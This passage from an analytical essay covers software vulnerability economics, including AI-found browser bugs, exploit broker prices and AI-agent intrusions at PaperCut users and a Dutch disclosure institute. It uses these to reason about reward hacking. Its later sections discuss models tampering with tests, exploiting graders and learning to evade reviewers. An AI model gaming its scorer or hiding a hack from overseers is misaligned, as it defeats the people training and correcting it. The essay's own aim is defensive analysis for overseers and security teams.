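Google began writing most new Android code in memory-safe languages and left most of the old code as it was. It reported that memory-safety flaws fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24% in 2024. The number of these flaws also fell, from 223 in 2019 to 85 in 2022, so their share did not shrink only because other kinds of flaw became more common.

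Changing only new code helped so much because safer languages cut a, the rate at which new flaws are added, to nearly zero for this class, while ordinary bug fixing gradually removed the old ones. With an average lifetime of four years, about 29% of the old flaws would remain after five years. The real figure is probably higher, because the average leaves out flaws that nobody has found. Other kinds of flaw still appear, such as when a program correctly enforces the wrong rule about who may read a file.

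Android seems to be stronger evidence of lasting progress than anything in the OpenBSD dispute. Reports of old flaws could fall because people searched less, but that would not explain why reports of one class of flaw fell so much faster than the rest.

### What AI models found in 2026

In early 2026, Mozilla used Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 to scan Firefox and fixed 22 security bugs it found. Mozilla then tried an early version of a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview. Firefox 150, released in April, fixed 271 vulnerabilities that this model had identified, according to a Mozilla statement quoted in Schneier (2026), *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*. The title uses "zero-days" loosely, since Mozilla described latent bugs, not exploited ones.

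Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 vulnerabilities as high severity, meaning that a visit to a malicious webpage could be enough for an attack. According to Security Boulevard's *Mozilla Fixes Record 423 Firefox Bugs in One Month* (2026), it fixed 423 vulnerabilities in total in April, compared with an average of 21.5 a month in 2025. Even without the 271, the April total is about seven times that average, and AI may also have found some of the others, since Mozilla was using several models.

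HotHardware reports that Google fixed 1,072 security flaws across Chrome versions 149 and 150, more than in the previous two years of releases combined. AI systems did much of the searching and drafted patches for engineers to review. One of the flaws had been in the code for 13 years.

Firefox's chief technology officer, Bobby Holley, concluded that defects are "finite" and that defenders can "finally find them all", according to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*. Mozilla wrote in *The zero-days are numbered* (2026) that it had seen no bug that an elite human researcher couldn't have found. If that's right, skilled attackers could have found these bugs too, so removing them was very valuable.

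A large haul shows that N was much larger than the old rate of fixes suggested and that f has gone up, but it isn't evidence that the supply is running out. Firefox's monthly fixes were still rising steeply at that point, with April's total about five times March's. The jump from 22 to 271 also came partly from a change of model (and perhaps from a bigger search), so it's hard to predict what the next model will find from what the last one left behind.

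The program in the middle row of the table settles at 500 flaws, with 100 added and 100 fixed each year. If an AI search removes 300 at once and people then go back to fixing 20% a year, the total climbs from 200 to about 400 in five years, erasing two-thirds of the gain. If the AI search becomes routine and permanently raises f to 60%, the total settles at 167. The supply would run out only if developers also stopped adding flaws, and AI tools that write more code, faster, could increase a.

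A series of searches would provide useful evidence. If the same model searched the same code again with the same budget and found almost nothing, it would have used up the flaws within its reach. If a stronger model then also found almost nothing, Holley's claim would look plausible. If the stronger model found many more, the supply was much larger than it seemed. If it found many only in recently written code, that would suggest new code was adding to the supply. Totals for one month or two browser versions can't distinguish these cases. The ages of the 271 and the 1,072 flaws would help, but one 13-year-old example is weak evidence. If flaw ages in Chromium follow an exponential distribution with a two-year average, about two flaws in 1,072 should be that old anyway.

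### Found, fixed and exploited

Finding flaws doesn't use up the supply until somebody fixes them. Until recently, AI-generated bug reports to open-source projects were mostly "unwanted slop", according to Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), and maintainers had to spend much longer checking a plausible report than someone had spent generating it. Better models have improved the reports, but people still have to deal with them. Of 1,611 AI-discovered findings that VulnCheck was tracking against a 90-day disclosure deadline, only 27 had a patch by 21 July 2026, according to *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (Garrity, 2026). Some of the findings were presumably recent, so more than 1.7% may eventually be fixed, but the figure suggests that outside a few well-staffed projects like Firefox and Chrome, repair rather than discovery now limits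 how fast flaws are removed.

Garrity also found that attackers had exploited 14 of 1,061 AI-discovered flaws by mid-2026, or 1.3%, close to the 1.4% ratio for all flaws in the same half-year. Anthropic had reported more than 23,000 findings from Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to Mythos Preview. These had led to 126 CVEs, one of them exploited, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows*. Garrity thinks that, for now, frontier models are more likely to help defenders strengthen software than help attackers find flaws first.

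His figures count against the fear that AI discovery would quickly produce a wave of attacks, but they are weaker evidence on whether the discoveries made anyone safer. A flaw may have gone unexploited because defenders fixed it in time, or because no attacker would have bothered with it. Both produce a low rate, but the first would be a success for AI discovery, while the second would be close to Rescorla's dense case. The two percentages also don't measure quite the same thing, because the 1.4% includes attacks on old flaws, while most AI-discovered flaws are new and attackers have had little time to use them.

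### Removing a class of reward hacks

Some reward hacks, such as the test tampering that METR reported, could be prevented as a class, much as memory-safe languages prevent many memory bugs. Overseers could penalise each trick as they discover it, which is instance repair, but the next model might edit a different file. Or they could keep the tests, the scoring program and the answers on a separate machine that the model can't reach. If the separation holds, every trick that depends on touching the scorer stops working, including those nobody has thought of. A model could still write code that passes weak tests and fails in ordinary use, just as a program written in Rust can still let the wrong users read a file.

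Removing a whole class of flaws is much harder to define for a learned reward model than for software. A compiler can check whether code stays within its memory because that is a precise property of the code. No one can check in the same way whether a reward model overrates an answer, because that would require the true reward, which the model only approximates. Where a task allows it, developers could replace the learned judge with a mechanical check. A program that verifies each step of a mathematical proof will reject a persuasive but invalid one, although it can't check whether the theorem is the one people wanted proved.

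Developers who claim to have removed a class of reward hacks should therefore define the class by more than a list of known examples. They could test the claim by training a stronger model against the repaired proxy, with at least as much optimisation as before, and looking for hacks of that class with an evaluation not used in training. They would also have to check graders built after the repair. Android improved because new code had the protection built in, and if engineers have to add the protection to each new grader by hand, some graders will go without it.

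## What exploit prices say about how hard software is to attack

The number of flaws found depends on how hard people look, so the price of a working exploit might be a better guide to security. If a skilled team needs a year to break into a phone, nobody will keep doing it for a few thousand dollars. A high price suggests that the phone is hard to attack, even if nobody knows how many flaws it has.

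### Who buys exploits

Brokers such as Zerodium and Crowdfense buy exploits from researchers and resell them, often to governments. Spyware companies need exploits to get their products onto phones. Defence contractors such as L3Harris's Trenchant develop exploits for the US government and its allies. Software vendors buy too, through bug bounties, which reward people for reporting a flaw privately so the vendor can fix it.

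*What Is a Bug Worth?* (Ellis, 2026) separates four goods that people often confuse: a defect, a building block that uses it, a chain of exploits, and access to a target. Their prices can differ greatly. In March 2025 the Russian broker Operation Zero offered up to $500,000 for an exploit that runs code in the messaging app Telegram after one click by the victim, and $1.5 million for one that needs no click. *Zero-day broker Operation Zero offers up to $4 million for Telegram exploits* (Paganini, 2025) reports that a chain that takes over the whole device could earn $4 million.

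### What buyers have offered for a phone

The most useful exploit to track over time is a zero-click chain, which takes full control of a phone without its owner tapping anything. The table below shows the highest published offers for such chains or close equivalents. Zerodium's offers come from *New zero-day startup offers $20 million*, Fortune (2016), The Hacker News and Security Affairs. The first of these also covers Advanced Security Solutions, which entered the market in 2025. Crowdfense's offers come from SecurityWeek's *Company Offering $30 Million for Android, iOS, Browser Zero-Day Exploits* and TrendAI's *Edge Under Siege*. Operation Zero's come from Paganini's *Russian zero-day broker is willing to pay $20M for zero-day exploits* (2023), and Apple's from its own announcements. The last column adjusts for US consumer prices, which rose by about 36% from 2015 to 2025.

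| Date | Buyer | What the buyer wanted | Top offer | In 2025 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Zerodium | Tools to hack iPhones | $1M | $1.4M |
| Sept 2016 | Zerodium | Full access to an iPhone | $1.5M | $2.0M |
| Jan 2019 | Zerodium | Remote takeover of an iPhone | $2M | $2.5M |
| Sept 2019 | Zerodium | Zero-click chain, Android | $2.5M | $3.1M |
| 2019 | Crowdfense | Zero-click chain, iPhone or Android | $3M | $3.8M |
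| Sept 2023 | Operation Zero | Full chain, iPhone or Android | $20M | $21M |
| 2024 | Crowdfense | Zero-click chain, iPhone | $7M | $7.2M |
| 2024 | Crowdfense | Zero-click chain sent by text message | $9M | $9.2M |
| 2025 | Advanced Security Solutions | Tools to hack any smartphone | $20M | $20M |
| Nov 2025 | Apple | Zero-click chain, reported to Apple | $2M (over $5M with bonuses) | $2M (over $5M) |

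No broker seems to have published a newer price list in 2026. TrendAI surveyed public price lists early that year and still used Crowdfense's from 2024. Apple's maximum bounty was also unchanged in August, according to MacRumors' *Apple Limits Bug Bounty Submissions After Flood of AI Slop* (2026).

After inflation, Zerodium's top iPhone offer grew by about 17% a year from 2015 to 2019. Crowdfense's grew by 14% a year from 2019 to 2024, or by 20% if the text-message offer is used as the endpoint. Zerodium's $1 million offer in 2015 may have been a special offer, since Fortune reports that the company had been paying $500,000 before it raised the price in 2016. Measured from the 2016 price, Zerodium's offer grew by only about 8% a year to 2019.

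Combining different buyers into one series gives a higher growth rate of 31% a year after inflation, from Zerodium's $1 million in 2015 to the newcomer's $20 million in 2025. But much of that growth is probably a difference between buyers, since Operation Zero was already offering nearly three times as much in 2023 as Crowdfense offered for an iPhone chain in 2024. The growth rate for the same buyer and a similar good, 10–20% a year, is a fairer summary.

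### From the price to the difficulty

Anyone who takes these offers as evidence that phones have become harder to attack needs three premises:

1. Published offers rise and fall with the prices of real deals.
2. The prices of real deals rise and fall with the cost of developing an exploit.
3. That cost rises because the software has become harder to attack.

An offer costs a broker nothing until someone accepts it, so a broker can post a high one for publicity. CPO Magazine raises the possibility that Operation Zero never meant to pay anywhere near $20 million. Sergey Zelenyuk, who heads Operation Zero, told reporters that his competitors probably pay more than their outdated lists suggest, according to SecurityWeek. Published offers could therefore be higher or lower than what brokers actually pay. Crowdfense's entire $30 million budget would also cover only three exploit chains at $9 million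 each.

Prices from real exploit deals are rarely public, but a criminal case revealed some. Williams, an executive at Trenchant, stole at least eight exploit components from his employer and sold them to a Russian broker. The US Department of Justice puts the contracts at up to $4 million, of which he received $1.3 million, so even a signed contract can overstate what the seller gets. Zero Day's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer Sentenced* reports that his first contract, with Operation Zero, was for about $240,000. These sums are far below the top offer of $20 million, but they don't show that the offer was fake, because he was selling components and Operation Zero's advertised range started at $200,000.

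Apple's payments also suggest that the highest listed price can be a poor guide to what buyers typically pay. By October 2025 the company had paid over $35 million to more than 800 researchers, or about $44,000 each. It mentions several rewards of $500,000 but none of $1 million, which was then the maximum. Still, an unclaimed offer can be informative. Apple has never received a complete no-click bypass of Gatekeeper, the Mac's check on newly installed apps, and now offers $100,000 for one. If that reward stays unclaimed, anyone able to build a bypass presumably either finds the work too expensive or can sell the bypass for more elsewhere.

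The second premise is weaker. Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, point out that an exploit's price also depends on how useful and scarce it is, whether the buyer gets it exclusively, the legal risk, and whether there is a cheaper way to reach the same goal. Secrecy is especially valuable. TrendAI, which runs the hacking contest Pwn2Own, estimates that brokers offer 20 to 40 times as much as the contest does for a phone exploit chain. Contest entries may well be less complete, but a gap that large probably also exists because vendors patch whatever contestants demonstrate.

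Buyers who pay for exclusivity don't always get it. Google found that an iPhone exploit kit called Coruna passed from a surveillance company's customer to suspected Russian spies and then to criminals in China during 2025, according to The Hacker News' *Coruna iOS Exploit Kit Uses 23 Exploits Across Five Chains* (2026). The kit contained 23 exploits, combined into five chains. Nobody knows how it changed hands. If a developer can sell the same chain three times, each price might cover only a third of the cost of developing it.

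Legal risk can also raise the price of an exploit without any change in the software. Operation Zero deals only with non-NATO countries, and Williams got 87 months in prison for selling to a Russian broker, so a Western researcher would want a lot of money to take that legal risk. The United States sanctioned Operation Zero in February 2026, according to Baker McKenzie. The sanctions came too late to explain the $20 million offer of 2023, but they are a reason not to treat any future increase as evidence that phones have become more secure.

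### What the price of a phone leaves out

Some price changes seem to result from better security. When Zerodium raised its Android price in September 2019, its chief executive, Chaouki Bekrar, said that security improvements had made full exploit chains very hard and slow to develop. CERT-EU (2019), the cybersecurity team for EU institutions, also thought this was the likely cause. At the same time, Zerodium cut its offer for a one-click iPhone chain from $1.5 million to $1 million, according to iTnews' *Android exploits now pay more than iOS ones*. AppleInsider's *Exploit resellers report glut of iOS vulnerabilities* reports that brokers blamed a "flood" of iPhone exploits. Either iPhones had become easier to attack or more people had learned how to attack them.

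Prices are still a bad measure of relative difficulty. In 2016 Bekrar said that sophisticated exploits were about 7.5 times harder on the iPhone than on Android. Three years later his company, Zerodium, was paying 25% more for Android exploits. Android's security is unlikely to have improved that much relative to the iPhone's in that time. According to The Register (2019), Zerodium said that its prices depended on a product's popularity as well as its security.

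Even when hardening does raise prices, the rise may be evidence that redesign works, and only weak evidence that fixing flaws one at a time does. As phones gain layers of defence, attackers have to chain together more flaws. If a chain once needed two flaws and cost $2 million, and now needs five and costs $4 million, the phone is harder to attack, but the cost per flaw has fallen from $1 million to $800,000. Apple attributes the growing difficulty to defences such as Lockdown Mode, which users can switch on, and Memory Integrity Enforcement, which blocks many memory attacks.

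Phones are also among the best-defended products on the market. Crowdfense offers $100,000 for an exploit that runs code on a Cisco or Fortinet network device, about a seventieth of its top iPhone price. TrendAI argues that such exploits are underpriced for the access they give. A simpler explanation for the low price is that they are easy to make. Demand seems to be high, given how many of the zero-days Google tracked in 2025 were in such products. This is some of the best evidence that prices roughly follow the cost of making an exploit. But Crowdfense offers the same $100,000 for seven brands, so it probably isn't measuring the difficulty of each one very carefully. It lists Ivanti and F5, two other makers of network equipment, without a public price.

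A $7 million price for an iPhone exploit does little to protect a company whose staff carry iPhones if an attacker can get in through the company's firewall for $100,000.

### A price that doubles for two different reasons

Suppose that several teams can build a phone chain, and that some can do it more cheaply than others. Let P be the price in millions of dollars and Q the number of chains sold in a year. Supply is P = cQ, where a larger c means that the work is harder. Demand is Q = D − P, where a larger D means that buyers want more chains at any given price. Solving the two equations gives

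P = cD/(1 + c).

| | Difficulty c | Demand D | Price | Chains sold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.5 | 6 | $2M | 4 |
| Buyers want more | 0.5 | 12 | $4M | 8 |
| Phones get harder to attack | 2 | 6 | $4M | 2 |

When buyers want more exploit chains, the price doubles and makes it worthwhile for less efficient teams to take part, but each team's costs stay the same. When phones get harder to attack, the price also doubles, but each chain costs four times as much to build.

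The number of chains sold would distinguish the two cases, because it doubles in one and halves in the other. Demand does seem to have grown. Operation Zero explained its $20 million offer by "high demand on the market", and *New zero-day startup offers $20 million* attributes the recent rise in prices to both demand and better security. If demand and security both increase, sales could rise or fall. Analysts would then need to know how many hours teams of similar skill spend on each finished chain, including failed attempts, and how many flaws each chain uses. If the hours double because a chain needs twice as many flaws, each flaw is as easy to exploit as before.

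Nobody publishes sales figures for phone exploit chains. Google's count of phone zero-days can't replace them, because it doesn't count chains. Research on criminal markets is more advanced. *Economic Factors of Vulnerability Trade and Exploitation* (2017) analysed one such market and found a strong correlation between trading activity and the likelihood that attackers would use an exploit. *Malware and Exploits on the Dark Web* (2022) notes that the most expensive exploits are probably sold in more secretive places.

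### Whether AI has made exploits cheaper

No good public evidence shows that AI has lowered the price of a zero-click exploit chain for phones. Vlcek argues in *The Economics of Security Vulnerabilities* that discovery isn't becoming a commodity, because brokers pay up to $9 million for a chain even though asking a frontier model to find a flaw costs pennies. But the $9 million figure matches Crowdfense's 2024 offer, so it isn't evidence of how the market responded to 2026 models. Vlcek's company, AISLE, also sells AI tools for finding and fixing flaws.

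Cheap searching may not make confirmed flaws much cheaper anyway. Pesoli and colleagues calculate the cost of each confirmed flaw as

(C_G + C_V)/(N_c × π_s),

where C_G is the cost of generating N_c candidate reports, C_V is the cost of checking them, and π_s is the share that turn out to be genuine. Suppose a model produces 1,000 reports for $2,000, an engineer spends an hour on each at $100 an hour, and 5% are genuine. Each confirmed flaw costs $2,040. If the model were free, it would still cost $2,000. Turning the flaw into a reliable chain would cost more again.

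AI may have made some of that later work faster. In May 2026 the security firm Calif, which later found PHP2Shell, disclosed a two-flaw exploit that gave full control of a Mac with Apple's newest memory protection. Three people built it in five days with Mythos Preview, according to *AI批量轰炸苹果bug赏金计划，审核团队已下线* (程, 2026). The five days started after the team had noticed something interesting, so they may leave out much of the search. The exploit also requires the attacker to be running code on the Mac already, which makes it a much smaller achievement than a zero-click phone chain. Nobody has reported how long the same team would have taken without the model. Researchers have measured the cost of AI-written exploits for flaws that vendors have already patched, but finding and exploiting an unknown flaw is harder.

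Bounties for ordinary bugs have changed more visibly. 程 reports that GitHub cut its public rewards sharply in July 2026 and that Apple capped submissions in August. These changes might mean that real flaws have become easier to find, or that vendors are tired of reading bad reports. The founder of the software project curl got 20 reports in the first three weeks of 2026, and none described a real vulnerability.

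A fall in exploit prices would not necessarily mean that software had become easier to attack, because exploits are also worth less to buyers if they stop working sooner. *Introducing the Half-Day* (d'Antoine, 2026) uses "half-day" for an exploit that the vendor doesn't know about, in software that AI models search so heavily that somebody will probably find the flaw soon. Suppose a government will pay $250,000 for each month of access to a phone. An exploit chain that lasts 24 months is worth $6 million to it, and one that lasts four months is worth $1 million. The price has fallen by five-sixths, but each chain takes as much work as before, and the government now needs six of them for two years of access. d'Antoine, who runs the security company Margin Research, expects exploits to have shorter lives and the market to be more volatile, but she gives no prices that would test this.

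### The cost of finding a reward hack

Nobody seems to run a market in reward hacks, but developers can measure how much work it takes to find one more directly than an outsider can for an exploit. After each repair to a grader, they could have the same model search for a new hack and record the compute it uses, or have experts search and record their hours. They would need to decide in advance how large a gap between score and quality counts as a hack. If the first hack takes 10 hours of computing and the sixth takes 1,000, the repairs have made the grader harder to exploit, at least for that model. Rising demand can distort exploit prices but not this measurement.

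Gao, Schulman and Hilton came close to this kind of measurement when they optimised against a reward model until performance dropped. But developers would have to repeat the search with each new model, because a stronger one might find in 10 hours an exploit that took its predecessor 1,000 hours.

A high cost of finding exploits also protects a grader less than it protects a phone. A government can decide that $7 million is too much for an iPhone exploit chain and not buy one. Reinforcement learning searches for high-scoring behaviour whether or not anybody wants a hack, and the developer has already paid for the computing. A hack that takes 1,000 hours of computing to find may well turn up in a training run that uses 100,000.

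## The defender's dilemma and the attacker's dilemma

A defender has to close every way in, while an attacker needs only one, so a company with well-protected phones can still be breached through a weak firewall. Security specialists call this the defender's dilemma. *Gaming Security by Obscurity* calls it the Fortification Principle and lists it among the field's generally accepted views, but goes on to question it.

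For the RAND Corporation study *The Defender's Dilemma*, Libicki, Ablon and Webb (2015) interviewed chief information security officers, who were willing to cooperate with the government after an attack but otherwise showed little interest in its efforts. The study still suggests that governments could collect and share knowledge of how systems fail. This could help defenders, because few organisations suffer enough break-ins to learn from their own experience every way an attacker can get in.

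Attackers have the opposite problem. Bejtlich (2009), in *Defender's Dilemma vs Intruder's Dilemma*, pointed out that an intruder has to avoid every detector because the defender needs to notice only one sign of the intrusion to start responding. Each additional machine the intruder breaks into makes detection more likely.

### One gap and one alarm

Let n be the number of entry points to a network and p the chance that any one of them is open. The chance that at least one is open is

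1 − (1 − p)^n.

If each of 200 entry points independently has a 1% chance of being open, there is an 87% chance that at least one is open. The defender has secured 198 of them on average, but an attacker can still usually get in. To reduce the 87% to 10%, the defender would have to cut each entry point's chance of being open to about 0.05%, a reduction by a factor of about 19.

Bejtlich's argument has the same form. If an attack takes k steps and the defender has a chance q of noticing each one, the chance of noticing the attack at some point is

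1 − (1 − q)^k.

For six steps, each noticed with probability 30%, this is 88%. Detectors that miss 70% of steps therefore still catch most attacks.

If noticing an attack always stopped it, the attacker would find a way in and complete the attack about 10% of the time (87% × 12%). But the attacker can try again. If the same entry point stays open, there is a 71% chance that at least one of ten separate attempts goes unnoticed, unless the defender learns from the failed ones.

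Attackers can also take fewer steps. In the formula, cutting the attack from six steps to two lowers the chance of detection from 88% to 51%. *Incident Detection Paradigms* (2009), another post on Bejtlich's TaoSecurity blog, concedes that intruders who stay only briefly and take little data are harder to detect, but argues that such limited intrusions are good for the defence anyway. That is less reassuring if an intruder can do serious damage in a few minutes.

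### When the gaps are connected

Both results assume independence, which means that knowing one entry point is open doesn't change the odds for the others. Suppose instead that one settings file controls all 200 entry points and has a 1% chance of being wrong. Each entry point still has a 1% chance of being open, but the chance that at least one is open is now also 1%. The defender is much less likely to have a gap, but if the file is wrong, all 200 entry points are open at once.

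Detection gets worse when misses are correlated across steps. If one program watches all six steps, and 70% of attackers know how to evade it completely, the chance of detection is 30%, and extra steps don't raise it. Attackers also differ in skill. Suppose the defender notices 5% of the steps that skilled attackers take and 55% of the steps that careless ones take. If the two groups are equally common, the average is still 30% per step, but the defender notices only 63% of six-step attacks overall and 26% of those by skilled attackers.

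The defender's formula also assumes that attackers can find an open entry point without effort. An attacker who has time to try only 20 of the 200 has an 18% chance of finding an opening, not 87%. This is a good reason to think the defender's dilemma overstates the danger, although it weakens as automated tools make each attempt faster.

### Alarms and responses

Detecting an attack helps only if someone responds before the attacker finishes. Suppose each alarm goes off as a step begins, and the response takes as long as three of the six steps. Only an alarm in the first half of the attack then leaves enough time to respond, so the chance of stopping the attack falls from 88% to 66%. If the response takes as long as all six steps, the chance is zero, however good the detectors are.

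Staff also have to believe the alarm. *Hackers breached DHS after alarms were twice ruled 'false positives'* (Amir, 2026) reports that an intrusion at the US Department of Homeland Security raised two alarms and officials dismissed both. Making detectors more sensitive can worsen this problem. If a security team gets 100 false alarms a day and has time to investigate 50, a real alarm has about an even chance of being investigated. That cuts q from 30% to 15% and the chance of catching a six-step attack from 88% to 62%.

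The security firm Kaspersky found that malicious activity had lasted more than three months in 31% of the incidents it analysed (Davison, 2026, *Missed incidents and threat response gaps compromise businesses*). The figure comes from its compromise-assessment division, whose customers may already suspect that they have missed an intrusion, so the share could be lower elsewhere.

Even a quick response may not be enough. IntelFusions' *One SOC caught CISA's red team in 2 minutes. One never did* (2026) describes how CISA's testers ran the same simulated attack on two US critical infrastructure organisations at once in 2026. The testers took over the entire Windows network at both, even though staff at one organisation caught the first malicious file and took the affected machines off the network in 2 to 20 minutes. At the other, thousands of false alarms buried the real ones and nobody responded.

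Taking a machine offline removes the attacker's access to only that machine. After the alarm, the defender has to find every foothold, while the attacker needs only one to survive, so the defender's dilemma applies again. If the attacker has five footholds and the defender has a 90% chance of finding each, there is a 41% chance that at least one remains.

### 440 break-ins and 12 takeovers

PaperCut makes print management software that is popular with schools. On 31 August 2026, four days after the company published an advisory about two flaws, an attacker used AI agents to compare the software before and after the patch and build an exploit. The security firm GreyNoise was watching the attacker's server and worked out the timing. The attacker first ran code on a victim's machine just under four hours after starting work. The next morning, hundreds of agents began the main campaign and broke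 into at least 11 organisations in 26 seconds.

| What the attacker achieved | Victims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the PaperCut installation | 440 | 100% |
| Theft of login credentials | 280 | 64% |
| Theft of operating-system or domain secrets | 147 | 33% |
| Domain-administrator access | 12 | 3% |

The last row matters most because a domain administrator controls a whole organisation's Windows accounts and machines. The 440 installations belonged to 395 identified organisations and some others that GreyNoise couldn't name.

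The 3% takeover rate is a poor measure of how well the victims defended themselves. The attacker hadn't followed up on every break-in when GreyNoise last looked, and some victims went untouched for days, so internal defences did not necessarily stop the other 97% of these attacks. GreyNoise's timeline lists 78 organisations in the first hour, apparently with eight takeovers among them, which would be a rate of about 10%.

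The successful takeovers are more informative, because each needed a second weakness. In some cases the attacker recovered a privileged user's credentials from the PaperCut server. In others the victim hadn't patched two Windows flaws from 2021, had installed PaperCut on the machine that controls the domain, or ran it under an administrator's account. Once the attacker pursued a takeover, staff had between 5 and 144 minutes to respond before it succeeded.

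This attacker hid badly. GreyNoise had been tracking the server since early July because of attacks on other companies' products. Blackpoint Cyber's *Death by a Thousand PaperCuts* explains how the firm traced the break-ins to exposed infrastructure that held time-stamped records of the AI agents' work. By Bejtlich's standard, defenders had plenty of signs to act on. But the people who had those signs were outside researchers, who could warn the victims but not disconnect their servers.

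### Nineteen minutes, then nineteen hours

On 21 September 2026 an AI agent broke into the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure, whose mostly volunteer researchers look for flaws and warn the owners of affected systems. Help Net Security's *AI agent used Zammad zero-days to breach Dutch vulnerability disclosure non-profit* (2026) reports that the agent combined two zero-days in Zammad, a helpdesk program, and gained full control of the server in seconds. The attackers then got into other services and took data.

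The institute called the attack "loud and very very messy". The agent spoiled one of its attacks by guessing passwords at the same time, and its many explanatory comments made its work easier for investigators to reconstruct.

Detection reportedly took 19 minutes, and the response began 19 hours later. The 19-minute figure comes from Infosecurity Magazine's account of Dick O'Brien's November talk, but the dates in other sources don't fully agree. The institute's response team, DIVD CSIRT, dates the case from 22 September, which is consistent with a 19-hour delay. Muncaster (2026), in *Two Zero-Days Exploited in Attack on Dutch Institute for Vulnerability*, writes that the institute noticed the activity on 24 September, the day it published its first post about the attack.

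If the 19-hour figure is right, the delay was about eight times as long as the slowest PaperCut takeover. Cutting the detection time from 19 minutes to one would have made almost no difference. The institute says network segmentation and its staff's response kept the attackers from getting deeper, though some of the damage was already done. Segmentation, which restricts traffic between parts of a network, works even if nobody has read the alarm, so it was probably the main protection during those 19 hours.

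### Layers and stopgaps

Segmentation is one kind of layered defence, in which an attacker has to get through several barriers to reach anything valuable. If three barriers each let through 20% of attacks, and they fail independently, only 0.8% of attacks get through all three. The attacker needs an opening in every barrier, so the defender can stop an attack with any one of them. As with detectors, though, the benefit depends on the barriers failing independently. If the same stolen password opens all three, 20% of attacks could still get through.

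Defenders can also add a barrier while they wait for a patch. Neither Zammad flaw had a fix when the institute disclosed them, so it told users to upgrade to version 7 or take the software offline. Upgrading blocks the first step of the attack because the flaw that let strangers run code isn't exploitable in versions 7.0.0 to 7.1.3, although those versions still have the flaw that gave them full control of the machine. In the PaperCut campaign, a Cloudflare firewall that filters web requests stopped the attacker in at least one case.

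Temporary measures like these can greatly reduce exposure. With a half-life of 43 days, the average machine waits 62 days for its patch. If a filter goes up on day 2 and blocks 80% of attacks from then on, the average machine's exposure falls to the equivalent of about 14 unprotected days. To achieve that by patching alone, defenders would need a half-life of about 10 days. The gain shrinks if attackers learn to get around the filter, or if people put off the patch because the filter is working.

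### When more effort helps the attacker

AI tools can help both sides search for flaws, and Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, offer a simple model of what happens when both search harder. Let N be the number of flaws in a system, A the number the attacker finds and D the number the defender finds. If each side finds flaws at random, the expected number that only the attacker knows is

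A × (1 − D/N),

as long as neither side finds more than N. The table below applies this to a system with 100 flaws when both sides put in the same effort. The last column, which isn't in the paper, gives the chance that the attacker has at least one flaw the defender missed.

| Flaws found by each side | Expected flaws only the attacker knows | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | almost 100% |
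| 50 | 25 | almost 100% |
| 90 | 9 | almost 100% |
| 99 | 0.99 | 99% |
| 100 | 0 | 0% |

When both sides search only a little, they rarely find the same flaws, so more searching by both gives the attacker more flaws to exploit. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this "gap exploitation". Once the defender has found more than half of the flaws, it already knows about most of the ones the attacker finds, which they call "defensive saturation". They compare this to a wall along a whole border, which is much more than twice as useful as a wall along half of it because attackers can go around the half-wall.

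The last column shows why saturation takes so long to solve the defender's dilemma. When each side has found 90 of the 100 flaws, more effort clearly favours the defender, but the attacker still almost certainly has a flaw to use. Because the attacker needs only one secret flaw, the expected number can fall a long way before it makes much difference.

The model assumes that nobody adds new flaws, that each unit of effort finds as many flaws as the last, and that one side's discoveries are unrelated to the other's. Garfinkel and Dafoe report that allowing for diminishing returns or related discoveries doesn't change the basic pattern. Related discoveries favour the defender, and automated tools may well produce more of them than human researchers do. But Garfinkel and Dafoe expect automation to favour defenders decisively only if defenders can find a large majority of flaws and do so faster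 than new ones appear.

The model also assumes that the defender fixes every flaw it finds, which is a serious omission because patches arrive slowly. Suppose the defender fixes only a share φ of the flaws it finds. With equal effort x on both sides, the attacker has x(1 − φx/N) usable flaws on average, which grows until x reaches N/(2φ). If φ is below one half, that point is beyond N, so more searching helps the attacker until every flaw has been found. Few of the AI-discovered findings in Garrity's data had a patch by July 2026, so φ could easily be below one half outside the best-staffed projects.

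In *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*, Tabarrok (2023) is sceptical of predictions that a new technology will shift the balance toward attackers or defenders. The low rate at which attackers have exploited AI-discovered flaws so far is consistent with his view. The balance could still shift later, because in this model it depends on how much searching both sides have done, and AI has only recently made searching easy.

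### Which dilemma an overseer faces

During training, the overseer of a reward proxy mostly faces the defender's dilemma. An overseer could fix 199 of a grader's 200 weaknesses and still end up with a model that relies on the last one, because training makes whatever behavior scores well more common. The resources needed for each attempt also give little protection, since the attempts happen anyway as part of training.

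But a hack has to recur many times to shape a model's behaviour, so the overseer has many chances to notice it. Suppose 2% of a model's outputs contain the hack, and a reviewer who reads one of them recognises it half the time. Someone who reads 300 random outputs has a 95% chance of catching it at least once. This estimate also assumes that each chance to catch the hack is independent of the others. If the hack is a kind of answer that always convinces this reviewer, reading 3,000 outputs won't help, and systems that learn to avoid detection would be even harder to catch.

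Bejtlich complains that detection in network security depends on visibility, but security teams often don't own the computers they need to watch. AI developers are better placed, since they can record everything a model produces in training. They can also respond more thoroughly, by stopping the run and going back to a copy of the model saved before the hack appeared. Help Net Security's *Attackers plant remote access tools on compromised PaperCut servers* reports that PaperCut similarly advised customers to wipe any suspect server and restore a clean backup, and warned that a server could be compromised even if it showed none of the known signs. Restoring a saved model works only if the copy predates the hack.

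Garfinkel and Dafoe's model suggests that overseers should also care about how many weaknesses a proxy has. A grader that runs a fixed set of tests on a separate machine may have few enough for overseers to find nearly all of them. A learned reward model may overrate so many kinds of answer that overseers never come close to finding them all. Overseers can improve their odds by searching for hacks with a copy of the model they are training. The copy will probably find many of the same hacks as the model in training, and the defender benefits when the two sides' discoveries overlap.

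Observing one anomaly helps more when the hack does harm slowly. A legal model that pads its answers with citations does its damage over thousands of answers, so one attentive reviewer could prevent most of it. An agent that can delete a company's records might do all of its damage the first time it exploits a gap. Overseers need a safeguard in place before such actions, such as requiring a person to approve deletions, because even a response within 19 minutes would come too late.

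## Patches that reveal the flaw or create a new one

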